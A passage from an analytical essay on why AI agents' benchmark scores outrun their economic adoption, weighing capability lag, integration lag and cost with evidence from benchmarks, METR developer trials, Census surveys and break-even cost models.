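To measure the difference, a researcher could collect changes by people and by AI that pass the tests, hide who wrote them, and ask maintainers which they would accept. The human changes provide a baseline, since maintainers reject some of those too. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80 per cent of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of its passing changes, compared with 80 per cent of the passing changes written by people. Only 40 per cent of the agent's attempts are usable as they stand. As with the sepsis tool, a forecaster who relied on the 80 per cent test score would set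 the date of the capability too early.

### An exam made of professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this kind of mistake explains much of the gap between benchmark scores and economic results. The researchers worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work. Most began as projects that an expert had already completed, often over days or weeks. Sun said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027 (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, 2026).

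Programs grade most of the work by comparing it with the expert's, for example by measuring the surface of a machined part. An agent gets full credit only if everything is right. In Sun and colleagues' main comparison, on about 150 public tasks, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 24.0 per cent. PYMNTS reports 26.2 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper. The same system scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of work through text commands, but 23 per cent on the exam's tasks of that type.

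The agents score much higher with partial credit. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex earned an average of 65 per cent of the marks but passed only 38 per cent of the tasks. On the hardest group it passed none. A client who needs a finished product cares about the pass rate, but one who plans to finish the job himself may care more about the marks.

Sun and colleagues also studied why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three quarters of the cases, it misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach, often writing its own small program instead of using the software a specialist would use. They conclude that the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge, not an inability to carry out the steps. For a forecaster, this suggests that progress may differ between professions. Average marks for the leading models were below 25 per cent in education but between 50 and 55 per cent in business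 and law.

These results are already dated. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the exam among the tests on which the newer model set records.

### The newest models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own staff's work. Few employers would be more receptive to AI agents, because Epoch's researchers study AI and wanted to see how much of their work they could hand over. In an attempt the previous February, AI failed every task that one of the researchers set. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the marks on a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research.

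*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Slow procurement could not have caused that result, so capability lag still matters for whole jobs of this kind at the end of 2026.

This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A freelance project comes with a complete brief and ends on delivery, while an employee has to find out what colleagues need and do many kinds of work well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that computer work is only one part of most jobs, and that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

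Most benchmarks cover even less of a job than Epoch AI's tasks do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmark developers have neglected management and law and put too little weight on dealing with other people.

### Programmers with and without AI

Other experiments measure uplift while a person stays in charge of the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

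Developers normally choose when to use AI. If they use it for easy tasks, those tasks will go quickly whether or not the AI helps. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the two groups of tasks similar in other respects.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. It had actually increased their time by 19 per cent (METR's 95 per cent confidence interval is 2 to 39 per cent).

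That result is now dated, because it describes AI from the first half of 2025, used by developers who knew their code extremely well but had only moderate experience with AI. It is still useful evidence of capability lag for forecasts about that period. The developers had the tools and were free to use them, so purchasing delays don't explain the slowdown. Some of it may have come from inexperience with the tools, which would be a form of integration lag.

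METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time and the newcomers 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026).

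Some people refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 60 per cent on the other three. The average saving would be 25 per cent, but if the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the researchers will measure only 10 per cent.

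*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for such choices and estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high figure. No correction can recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted. METR also could not measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running.

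Researchers have therefore turned to less controlled evidence. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

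### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

Agents can do each part of a job well and still fail at the whole. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the first two steps right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.95 again:

*chance of success = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

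If the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish only about 36 per cent of 20-step tasks. To finish 95 per cent of them, it would have to get each step right 99.7 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore do well in a three-step demonstration, where it succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and still be too unreliable for the complete job.

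The model is too pessimistic if agents notice and correct their errors. If the agent above corrects four of every five, its uncorrected errors fall from 5 to 1 per cent per step, and it finishes 82 per cent of the tasks (0.99²⁰). In Pokémon Red, a player can recover from a wrong step such as walking into a wall. If one wrong step had ended the 112,000-step game, Claude Opus 4.7 would have had about one chance in 73,000 of finishing, even with 99.99 per cent reliability per step.

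Errors may also cluster, as they did for the agent that failed only on handwritten invoices. An agent that fails every step of one task in 20 and makes no other errors gets 95 per cent of steps right and finishes 95 per cent of the tasks.

The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence about which model fits. If small, independent errors were the main problem, agents should fail more often at projects that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that the time a person needed did not predict failure on the index, although it does in fields such as programming. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their own work, particularly in projects with complicated visual or interactive results. The second agent added in July 2026 was meant to help with this checking.

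Correction works only while a mistake is reversible. An invoice agent can fix a wrong budget code the next day, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The simple multiplication therefore remains a fair guide for steps nobody can undo. A firm might reasonably keep those steps from an agent and let it do the rest.

### One model, two scores

A controlled test also needs software that connects the model to the task, and the choice of software can greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on it, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

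ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had already seen this with the previous model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. With little reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

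OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Without them, its GPT-5.6 Sol model had to work out the game again after every move, and it lost access to its earliest moves as the record grew. Turning them on raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings used in its own products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies and the adapted one shows what a model can do with its maker's tools.

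Under the earlier rule for classifying connecting software, the two features belong to the product, because OpenAI wrote them once and offers them to every customer. The higher score is therefore the better measure of what was possible. Engineering is sometimes harder to assign. On the Berkeley exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2 per cent of the tasks when run in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4 per cent when run in Cursor. If a firm had to build something as good as Cursor for itself, the extra seven points would depend on integration.

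A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since another setup might have succeeded. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice between well-made setups, which limits how much a better setup can usually add. But a firm that tests an agent through an old connection that discards the agent's reasoning after every invoice could conclude that the agent is incapable, when the firm only needs to change two settings.

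## What data on use can reveal

A controlled test can show that an agent does a piece of work well enough, but a forecaster needs data on use to learn whether firms use it and, if they don't, why. A single adoption figure doesn't reveal the cause of a delay, but comparing groups of users can help, because different causes would produce different results.

### Three comparisons

Data on use allow three comparisons. The first, already made in the invoice example, is between low-friction adopters and everyone else. The second is between the number of people who try a system and the number who keep using it. The third is between breadth, the number of people or firms that have used a system, and depth, the amount of work they do with it.

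| Comparison | If capability lag is the cause | If integration lag is the cause | If cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-friction and high-friction adopters | Both use the system little | Low-friction adopters use it far more | Both use it little, except where the work is very valuable |
| Use after a trial | Users stop once they see the errors | Users who finish setting it up continue, and many never finish | Users stop when the discount ends |
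| Breadth and depth | Many people try it, but even experienced users rely on it for little | Depth grows with experience and differs between similar firms | Depth grows when the price falls |

Suppose 1,000 firms try an invoice agent and 700 stop within six months. When they stopped, and how far they had got, can help explain why. Firms that connected the agent to their accounts and gave up after it paid the wrong supplier have found a capability lag. Those that never managed to connect it have not tested how well it handles invoices. If most of the 700 cancelled in the month the free trial ended, price is the more likely reason.

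An outcome error would look different again, with wide, deep and lasting use but none of the predicted job losses or savings.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent by 1 November 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI grew by more than half in that year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI use would go from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in roughly nine years, compared with the usual 15 to 30 for older technologies. This estimate assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI, and it counts a firm as a user even if it used a chatbot only once in the two weeks.

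The wording of the survey question greatly affects the share of firms that report using AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) reports that the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, then about AI "in any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and gave the old name in brackets. The new name has made little visible difference, as the share dipped to 24.2 per cent and then reached 25.0.

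Firms predict their own use of AI fairly well, though they were too optimistic in 2023. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three that cover the end of 2025:

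| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI, each firm counting once | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers whose employer used AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Workers whose employer used language models, according to executives | 54% |

All of these figures can be right. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 per cent with at least 250 employ 56 per cent of the workforce. A figure that counts each firm once therefore mainly describes small firms, while one that weights firms by their number of employees mainly describes large ones. The 78 per cent includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, even a bank clerk who has never opened a chatbot.

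Survey results also depend on who answers. Allen notes that senior executives may feel under pressure to report AI use, while about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents don't know whether their firm uses it. Only about 10 per cent of businesses replied to the Bureau's detailed AI questions that winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI in September 2026 at more than half, over twice the Census figure. That number appears to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers are probably not typical firms.

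Adoption rates by firm size are a poor guide to friction. In Willison's averages of the Census data up to early October, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine and 23.3 per cent of those with one to four. These figures don't necessarily contradict Amodei's remark that start-ups adopt AI before large companies do, because a firm can answer yes if it has only one user. If each employee had a 1 in 500 chance of using AI in a way the firm would report, 39 per cent of firms with 250 employees would say yes, and fewer than 1 per cent of firms with three.

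A firm's age is a better measure of friction. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that younger firms used AI more. Integration lag would produce this pattern, but younger firms may also do more work that suits AI.

Figures on continued use are scarcer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 per cent of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day. These figures exclude people who have given up, so they don't show how many stopped. Among recent surveys of use at work, one found a fall and two others found a continued rise. Because the Census Bureau questions the same firms four or five times a year, it could work out how many stop using AI. If the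 share of firms using AI stayed at 20 per cent, the same firms might be using it all year, or 5 firms in 100 might start each quarter while 5 others stop.

### Faster than the computer, but for a small part of the work

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared how quickly people adopted generative AI, the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they find that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. In a slightly earlier round of their survey, reported by the Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 40 per cent had used it less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the computer after three.

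People could try ChatGPT for free on a computer and internet connection they already had. Its spread shows how fast people will try something when there is almost nothing to install, but it is weaker evidence of how fast an accounts department will let an agent pay suppliers.

Later rounds of the survey also measure how much workers use AI. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. It assisted with 6.3 per cent of all working hours and, by workers' own estimates, saved 2.2 per cent of total hours. For a typical user with a 40-hour week, that is about six and a half hours of assisted work and a little over two hours saved.

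Firms also use AI narrowly. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau's detailed survey, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

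Capability lag and integration lag could both produce this pattern. Comparing people who do the same work helps to separate them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but there was no task for which more than 70 per cent did.

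When a third of the people who do a task use AI for it, something about the workers or their employers probably matters as well as AI's ability, since few people would use AI for a task it was bad at. Bick and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. Selection may explain some of this, since people who got nothing out of AI may have stopped using it before they gained much experience.

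### Possible use and actual use

Another comparison is between AI use and *exposure scores*, which are economists' ratings of how much AI could affect each occupation. Bick and colleagues found that the scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on which score they used. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, while people with a lot of autonomy used it more. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may use it less because they have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. An invoice clerk who is not allowed to paste a supplier's bank details into a chatbot faces integration lag, however good the chatbot is.

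AI companies can observe use directly. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built a measure for Anthropic called *observed exposure*. They took the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and looked at which of them people use Claude for at work, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does by itself. A large gap between theoretical and observed exposure suggests that people are not yet using AI for much of what it could do.

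Such a gap is hard to measure from conversations because the company usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so a lawyer polishing a contract can look like an editor. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 per cent of workers. They conclude that occupational measures built from chats, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

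Data from one company's product have other weaknesses. If a bank switches from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic sees a fall in use although the bank uses as much AI as before. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that firms sending work to Claude through their own software delegated whole tasks in 77 per cent of uses, compared with about half of uses on the Claude website. They also suggest that some firms may have to modernise their data before AI can do complex work, which would be integration lag. But their data cover only firms that had already connected Claude to their software, so they leave out firms that gave up on modernising their data or never started.

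### A ceiling on delegation in 146 countries

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tried to measure what agents could take over in October 2026, regardless of what employers or the law allowed. They had two Claude models rate 18,796 tasks at one of four levels: no useful role, step-by-step help, partial delegation and full delegation. They used the lower rating when the models disagreed, then weighted the tasks by employment in 146 countries.

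By this measure, agents could do at least part of the tasks that take up 35.2 per cent of working time, but could complete only 2.5 per cent without a human step. For accounting associate professionals, who are close to the invoice clerks in the example, the models rated all the work as at least partly delegable and about a third as fully delegable. In office jobs, the most common barrier was access to systems or data, which affected between 64 and 74 per cent of the work. A firm can often remove that barrier by granting permissions, so much of the resulting delay would be integration lag.

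Across 101 countries, the delegable share correlated at 0.86 with use of Claude per working-age person. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs allowed. They found no sign of this. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.270).

This is evidence against a special delay in middle-income countries, but it does not show that adoption has kept up with capability. The test compares countries with one another and does not measure the overall level of adoption. If every country used AI for exactly a tenth of the work it could delegate, the correlation would be 1, even though nine tenths of that work was not being delegated.

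Across occupations, where differences in procedure might matter more, the correlation was only 0.69. Anthropic supplied both the models that rated the tasks and the usage figures, so the ratings and figures may agree partly because they share a bias. The ratings also depend on the instructions. When the researchers told the main model it was a coding agent with tools, it rated 56.8 per cent of a sample of tasks as at least partly delegable, instead of 37.6 per cent.

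### Better-managed firms

If integration is the obstacle, firms that are good at changing how they work should adopt AI sooner. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) describes such a pattern in Britain, where firms with better management in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023, even after allowing for productivity, size, age, industry and location. Tracking performance and setting clear targets mattered most.

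The study compared firms that used AI with firms that considered it relevant but had not yet introduced it, leaving out firms with no use for it. Better management did not predict the use of robots or specialised software, and its link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as its link with AI. So the link with AI is not just a result of well-run firms buying more technology of every kind.

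This points to integration lag. If errors had been the main obstacle, good managers should have been no keener on AI than bad ones, and perhaps less keen. Well-run firms may also keep better data, which makes integration easier, or do more of the analytical work that suited the AI of 2023. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and it predates most of the agents that firms can buy now.

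### What surveys of failed pilots measured

The best-known figure on failure is that about 95 per cent of companies' generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) attributes it to a 2025 study by MIT's Project NANDA, which drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. However, a pilot can do its work without measurably affecting profit. If an agent saves each clerk an hour a day and the firm keeps all its clerks, profit may not change. If someone had predicted savings, that would be an outcome error.

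Costa argues that the models are good enough and that firms fail to connect them, govern them and organise around them. He divides a project into six stages and calculates that if 61 per cent of projects pass each stage, only about 5 per cent pass all six. But he describes his rates as illustrative, and the arithmetic would be the same if projects failed because the AI made mistakes. He also works for HCLTech, an IT-services firm, and has led projects of this kind for clients.

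Costa also cites a 2024 RAND study, based on interviews with 65 experts, that attributed failure mostly to organisational causes. The experts' opinions are useful, but to test the cause, researchers would have to give the same agent to firms with tidy and untidy records, or give a better agent to the same firms. Nothing in Costa's account of these studies suggests that anyone did this. In October 2025 the best agent still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so capability lag could also explain many of the failed pilots.

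### Twice as much code, but how much more software?

Programmers use AI more extensively than most workers, so their output gives an early view of what extensive use achieves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a simple capability lag. But developers under orders to double a count can also split one change into two, so the amount of software they produced may not have doubled.

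Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. The two percentages are compatible if coding is only part of the work on a release. Suppose it takes up 36 per cent of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 per cent of what it was, so a team can make 30 per cent more releases.

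Whether this is integration lag or outcome error depends on why the rest of the work did not speed up. If code is waiting for reviewers because firms have not yet changed their procedures, the cause is integration lag, and releases should catch up as firms automate more of the testing. If reviewers are busy correcting the AI's mistakes, as they were in some of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, capability is part of the cause. If nobody needed the extra code, it is an outcome error, and better procedures won't help.

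Lone developers could provide a test, because they don't have to wait for a colleague's review. If their releases rose as fast as their coding, slow organisations would be the likely cause of the gap elsewhere. The downloads already suggest some outcome error. New software takes time to find users, but slow review can't explain low demand for a program that has already been released.

It is too early to use that label for jobs. According to Tabarrok, when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change. A forecast of widespread dismissals by then was wrong. But most firms were not using AI, and most of those that did used it for little, so the automation that was supposed to cause the dismissals had not happened. Bonney and colleagues found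 that firms using AI in more of their functions were also more likely to report job cuts.

### Could national statistics hide the gains?

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Shallow use is enough to explain why AI's effect does not stand out in these figures. The share of working hours that AI saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent in just under two years. Even if workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, this increase would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

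Some economists also offer the *productivity J-curve* as an explanation. When firms adopt a technology that requires them to reorganise, productivity may fall at first and rise later. Suppose a firm's staff produce 100 units a year. AI makes them 3 per cent more productive, but they spend 5 per cent of their time cleaning up supplier records and rewriting approval rules. Output falls to 0.95 × 103, or about 98. The clean records will be useful for years, but statisticians don't count them as output, so productivity appears to drop. Once the job is done, output rises to at least 103.

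If this is happening across the economy, weak productivity figures are a sign that integration is still under way. But like "right but early", this explanation is credible only if it comes with predictions that could fail.

Data on how workers spend their time could show how much growth reorganisation is hiding. A constant amount of reorganisation each year lowers measured output but not its growth, so this hidden investment can hide growth only while it is increasing. Hiding one percentage point of growth for a year would require workers across the economy to spend an extra 1 per cent of their time on reorganisation, or about 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Hiding a point a year for three years would require 72 minutes a week more than at the start. Researchers could ask workers about this, and if the extra time were five minutes, the J-curve effect could not be hiding much growth.

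The theory also implies that firms that reorganised early should become more productive than similar firms that did not. If firms that finished reorganising in 2026 are no more productive than the others by 2028, the J-curve does not explain their weak results, and the problem was either the AI or the expected benefit. National figures may not be precise enough for this test. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over three years. Even if they are right, a gain of less than half a percentage point a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

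## When the system works but costs too much

Data on use can suggest that price is holding firms back, but they don't show how far the price has to fall. A firm can work this out by comparing the full cost of using an agent with the cost of a person doing the same task. The agent is worth using if

*running cost + checking cost + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work) < human cost*

and if the savings on all the firm's tasks add up to more than the fixed cost of integration.

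Suppose a task takes a clerk an hour and costs $50. An agent's attempt costs $4, and the clerk spends ten minutes checking it, which costs $8.33. If the agent has failed, the clerk does the task by hand. The table assumes that integration costs $100,000 and shows what happens at different success rates and checking times.

| Illustrative case | Expected cost per task | Saving per task | Tasks needed to repay integration |
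|---|---|---|---|
| 60% success, 10 minutes of checking | $32.33 | $17.67 | About 5,660 |
| 20% success, 10 minutes of checking | $52.33 | None | Never |
| 20% success, 10 minutes of checking, free agent | $48.33 | $1.67 | 60,000 |
| 60% success, 30 minutes of checking | $49.00 | $1.00 | 100,000 |

Each success saves $50 of work, and each attempt costs $12.33 including the check. The agent therefore breaks even at a success rate of 12.33/50, or about 25 per cent.

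### When "too expensive" means "too unreliable"

A finance director whose agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time is right that it costs more than a clerk. But the agent accounts for only $4 of the $52.33, and most of the rest pays for redoing its failures. Making the agent free would save only as much as raising its success rate by eight percentage points. The high cost comes from a capability lag, so a forecaster who waits for cheaper agents will probably wait too long.

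Checking can be just as expensive. If each case takes half an hour to check, an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time saves almost nothing. Predictability, in Rabanser and colleagues' sense, would help because a clerk could skip checking the cases in which the agent was rightly confident.

The rule also assumes that the clerk catches every failure. If the clerk misses one failure in every 2,000 tasks, and each miss costs the firm $10,000, that adds an average of $5 to the cost of each task.

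Small firms have a good reason to wait even when the agent saves money on each task. At 60 per cent success, a firm with 20,000 such tasks a year recovers the $100,000 it spent on integration in under four months. A firm with 500 needs more than eleven years, and would have replaced the system several times by then. This belongs to the cost barrier even though the money goes on integration, because the small firm needs cheaper integration or more tasks for the agent, and more time to integrate would not help.

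### Computer vision and the cost of a system for each firm

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to a whole economy. It covers computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. The researchers identified 420 tasks that a vision system might do, using an American database of occupations. They asked people who knew each task how accurate the work had to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years. In their model, a firm automates a task if the system costs less than the workers.

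One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6 per cent of their work, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save roughly $14,000 a year, or $70,000 over the system's life. Even the "bare-bones" system, with free data and free computing, needs $165,000 of engineering at the start and another $122,840 every year.

Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks firms would gain from automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the pay that went to vision tasks. The share rose to 49 per cent if costs were kept to a minimum, and to 88 per cent if one system could do each task for the entire economy, because thousands of firms would share the development cost.

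They also simulated falling costs. If the cost of a system halved every year from 2022, it would fall to a sixteenth by 2026, and the share of vision work worth automating would roughly double, to half. If costs fell by only 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. The share rises slowly because the tasks vary so much in value, from some that would not repay a $1,000 system to others that would justify one costing more than $100 million.

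These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they assume that a firm must adapt a model to each task with its own data. A firm can now rent a general model that accepts images. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace most specialised ones, partly because a manufacturer's photographs of its own parts would never reach the companies that train general models. That objection still applies to unusual parts, but much less to standard invoices.

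A newer estimate by much of the same team, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), allows for partial automation, in which AI does some of a task and a person finishes it. They argue that this is often cheapest in the long run, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. If every firm built its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, most of it through partial automation, and more than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing. If all the firms in an industry group shared a system, that share of pay would rise to 96.7 per cent.

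The two studies model costs differently, so the drop from 23 to 10.8 per cent does not mean that automation became less attractive between them. Both find that development costs are the main barrier and that sharing those costs among firms removes most of it. A vendor can do this by selling one invoice agent to many firms, but it first has to find customers, which Svanberg and colleagues expected to be slow.

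### What an agent costs per hour of work

Agents that do long tasks have a different cost problem, because each run uses a lot of computing power. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether agents were managing longer tasks only because more was spent on each one. He calculated an hourly cost by taking a task as long as METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate and dividing its cost by the hours a person would need.

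Ord read the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent. At first, task length grows proportionally faster than spending. After what Ord calls the "sweet spot", where an hour of work is cheapest, returns diminish until more spending achieves almost nothing. He put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

| Model | Cost per hour of human work at its cheapest | Cost on longer tasks |
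|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for tasks of an hour and a half |

Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He also noted that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices, estimated from an older model, may be several times too high.

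The method may also overstate costs. A model's time horizon at a given budget depends partly on whether it can finish tasks much longer than the horizon. Suppose raising the budget from $5 to $10 lets an agent complete a few four-hour tasks, which lifts its horizon to an hour and a half. Ord's calculation then puts the cost of an hour and a half of work at $10, although the agent may finish a typical task of that length for $1.

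Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it leaves out how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. To reach about 27 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year.

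The two arguments are compatible. Suppose o3 did cost $350 per hour of work. Since it fails half the time, the cost of an attempt would have to fall to $60, half the engineer's pay, to break even, ignoring the cost of checking its work. If costs fall fivefold to tenfold each year, that takes nine to thirteen months. Ord is right that a new ability may be unaffordable when it first appears, but even his most expensive example implies a delay of only about a year. The delay would grow only if each new ability started at a higher multiple of human pay than the last.

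Reliability may matter more than price for the longest tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) offers a rough model in which an agent's chance of success halves with every "half-life" of task length. Suppose the half-life is one hour, each attempt costs $4 for every hour the task would take a human, and the agent tries again until it succeeds. The agent then costs less than a $50-an-hour worker on tasks of up to 3.6 hours. Halving the price extends this to 4.6 hours, and doubling the half-life extends it to 7.3. Like the earlier 20-step calculation, the model leaves out error correction, and it also assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing.

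### Cheaper for the same work, dearer for the best

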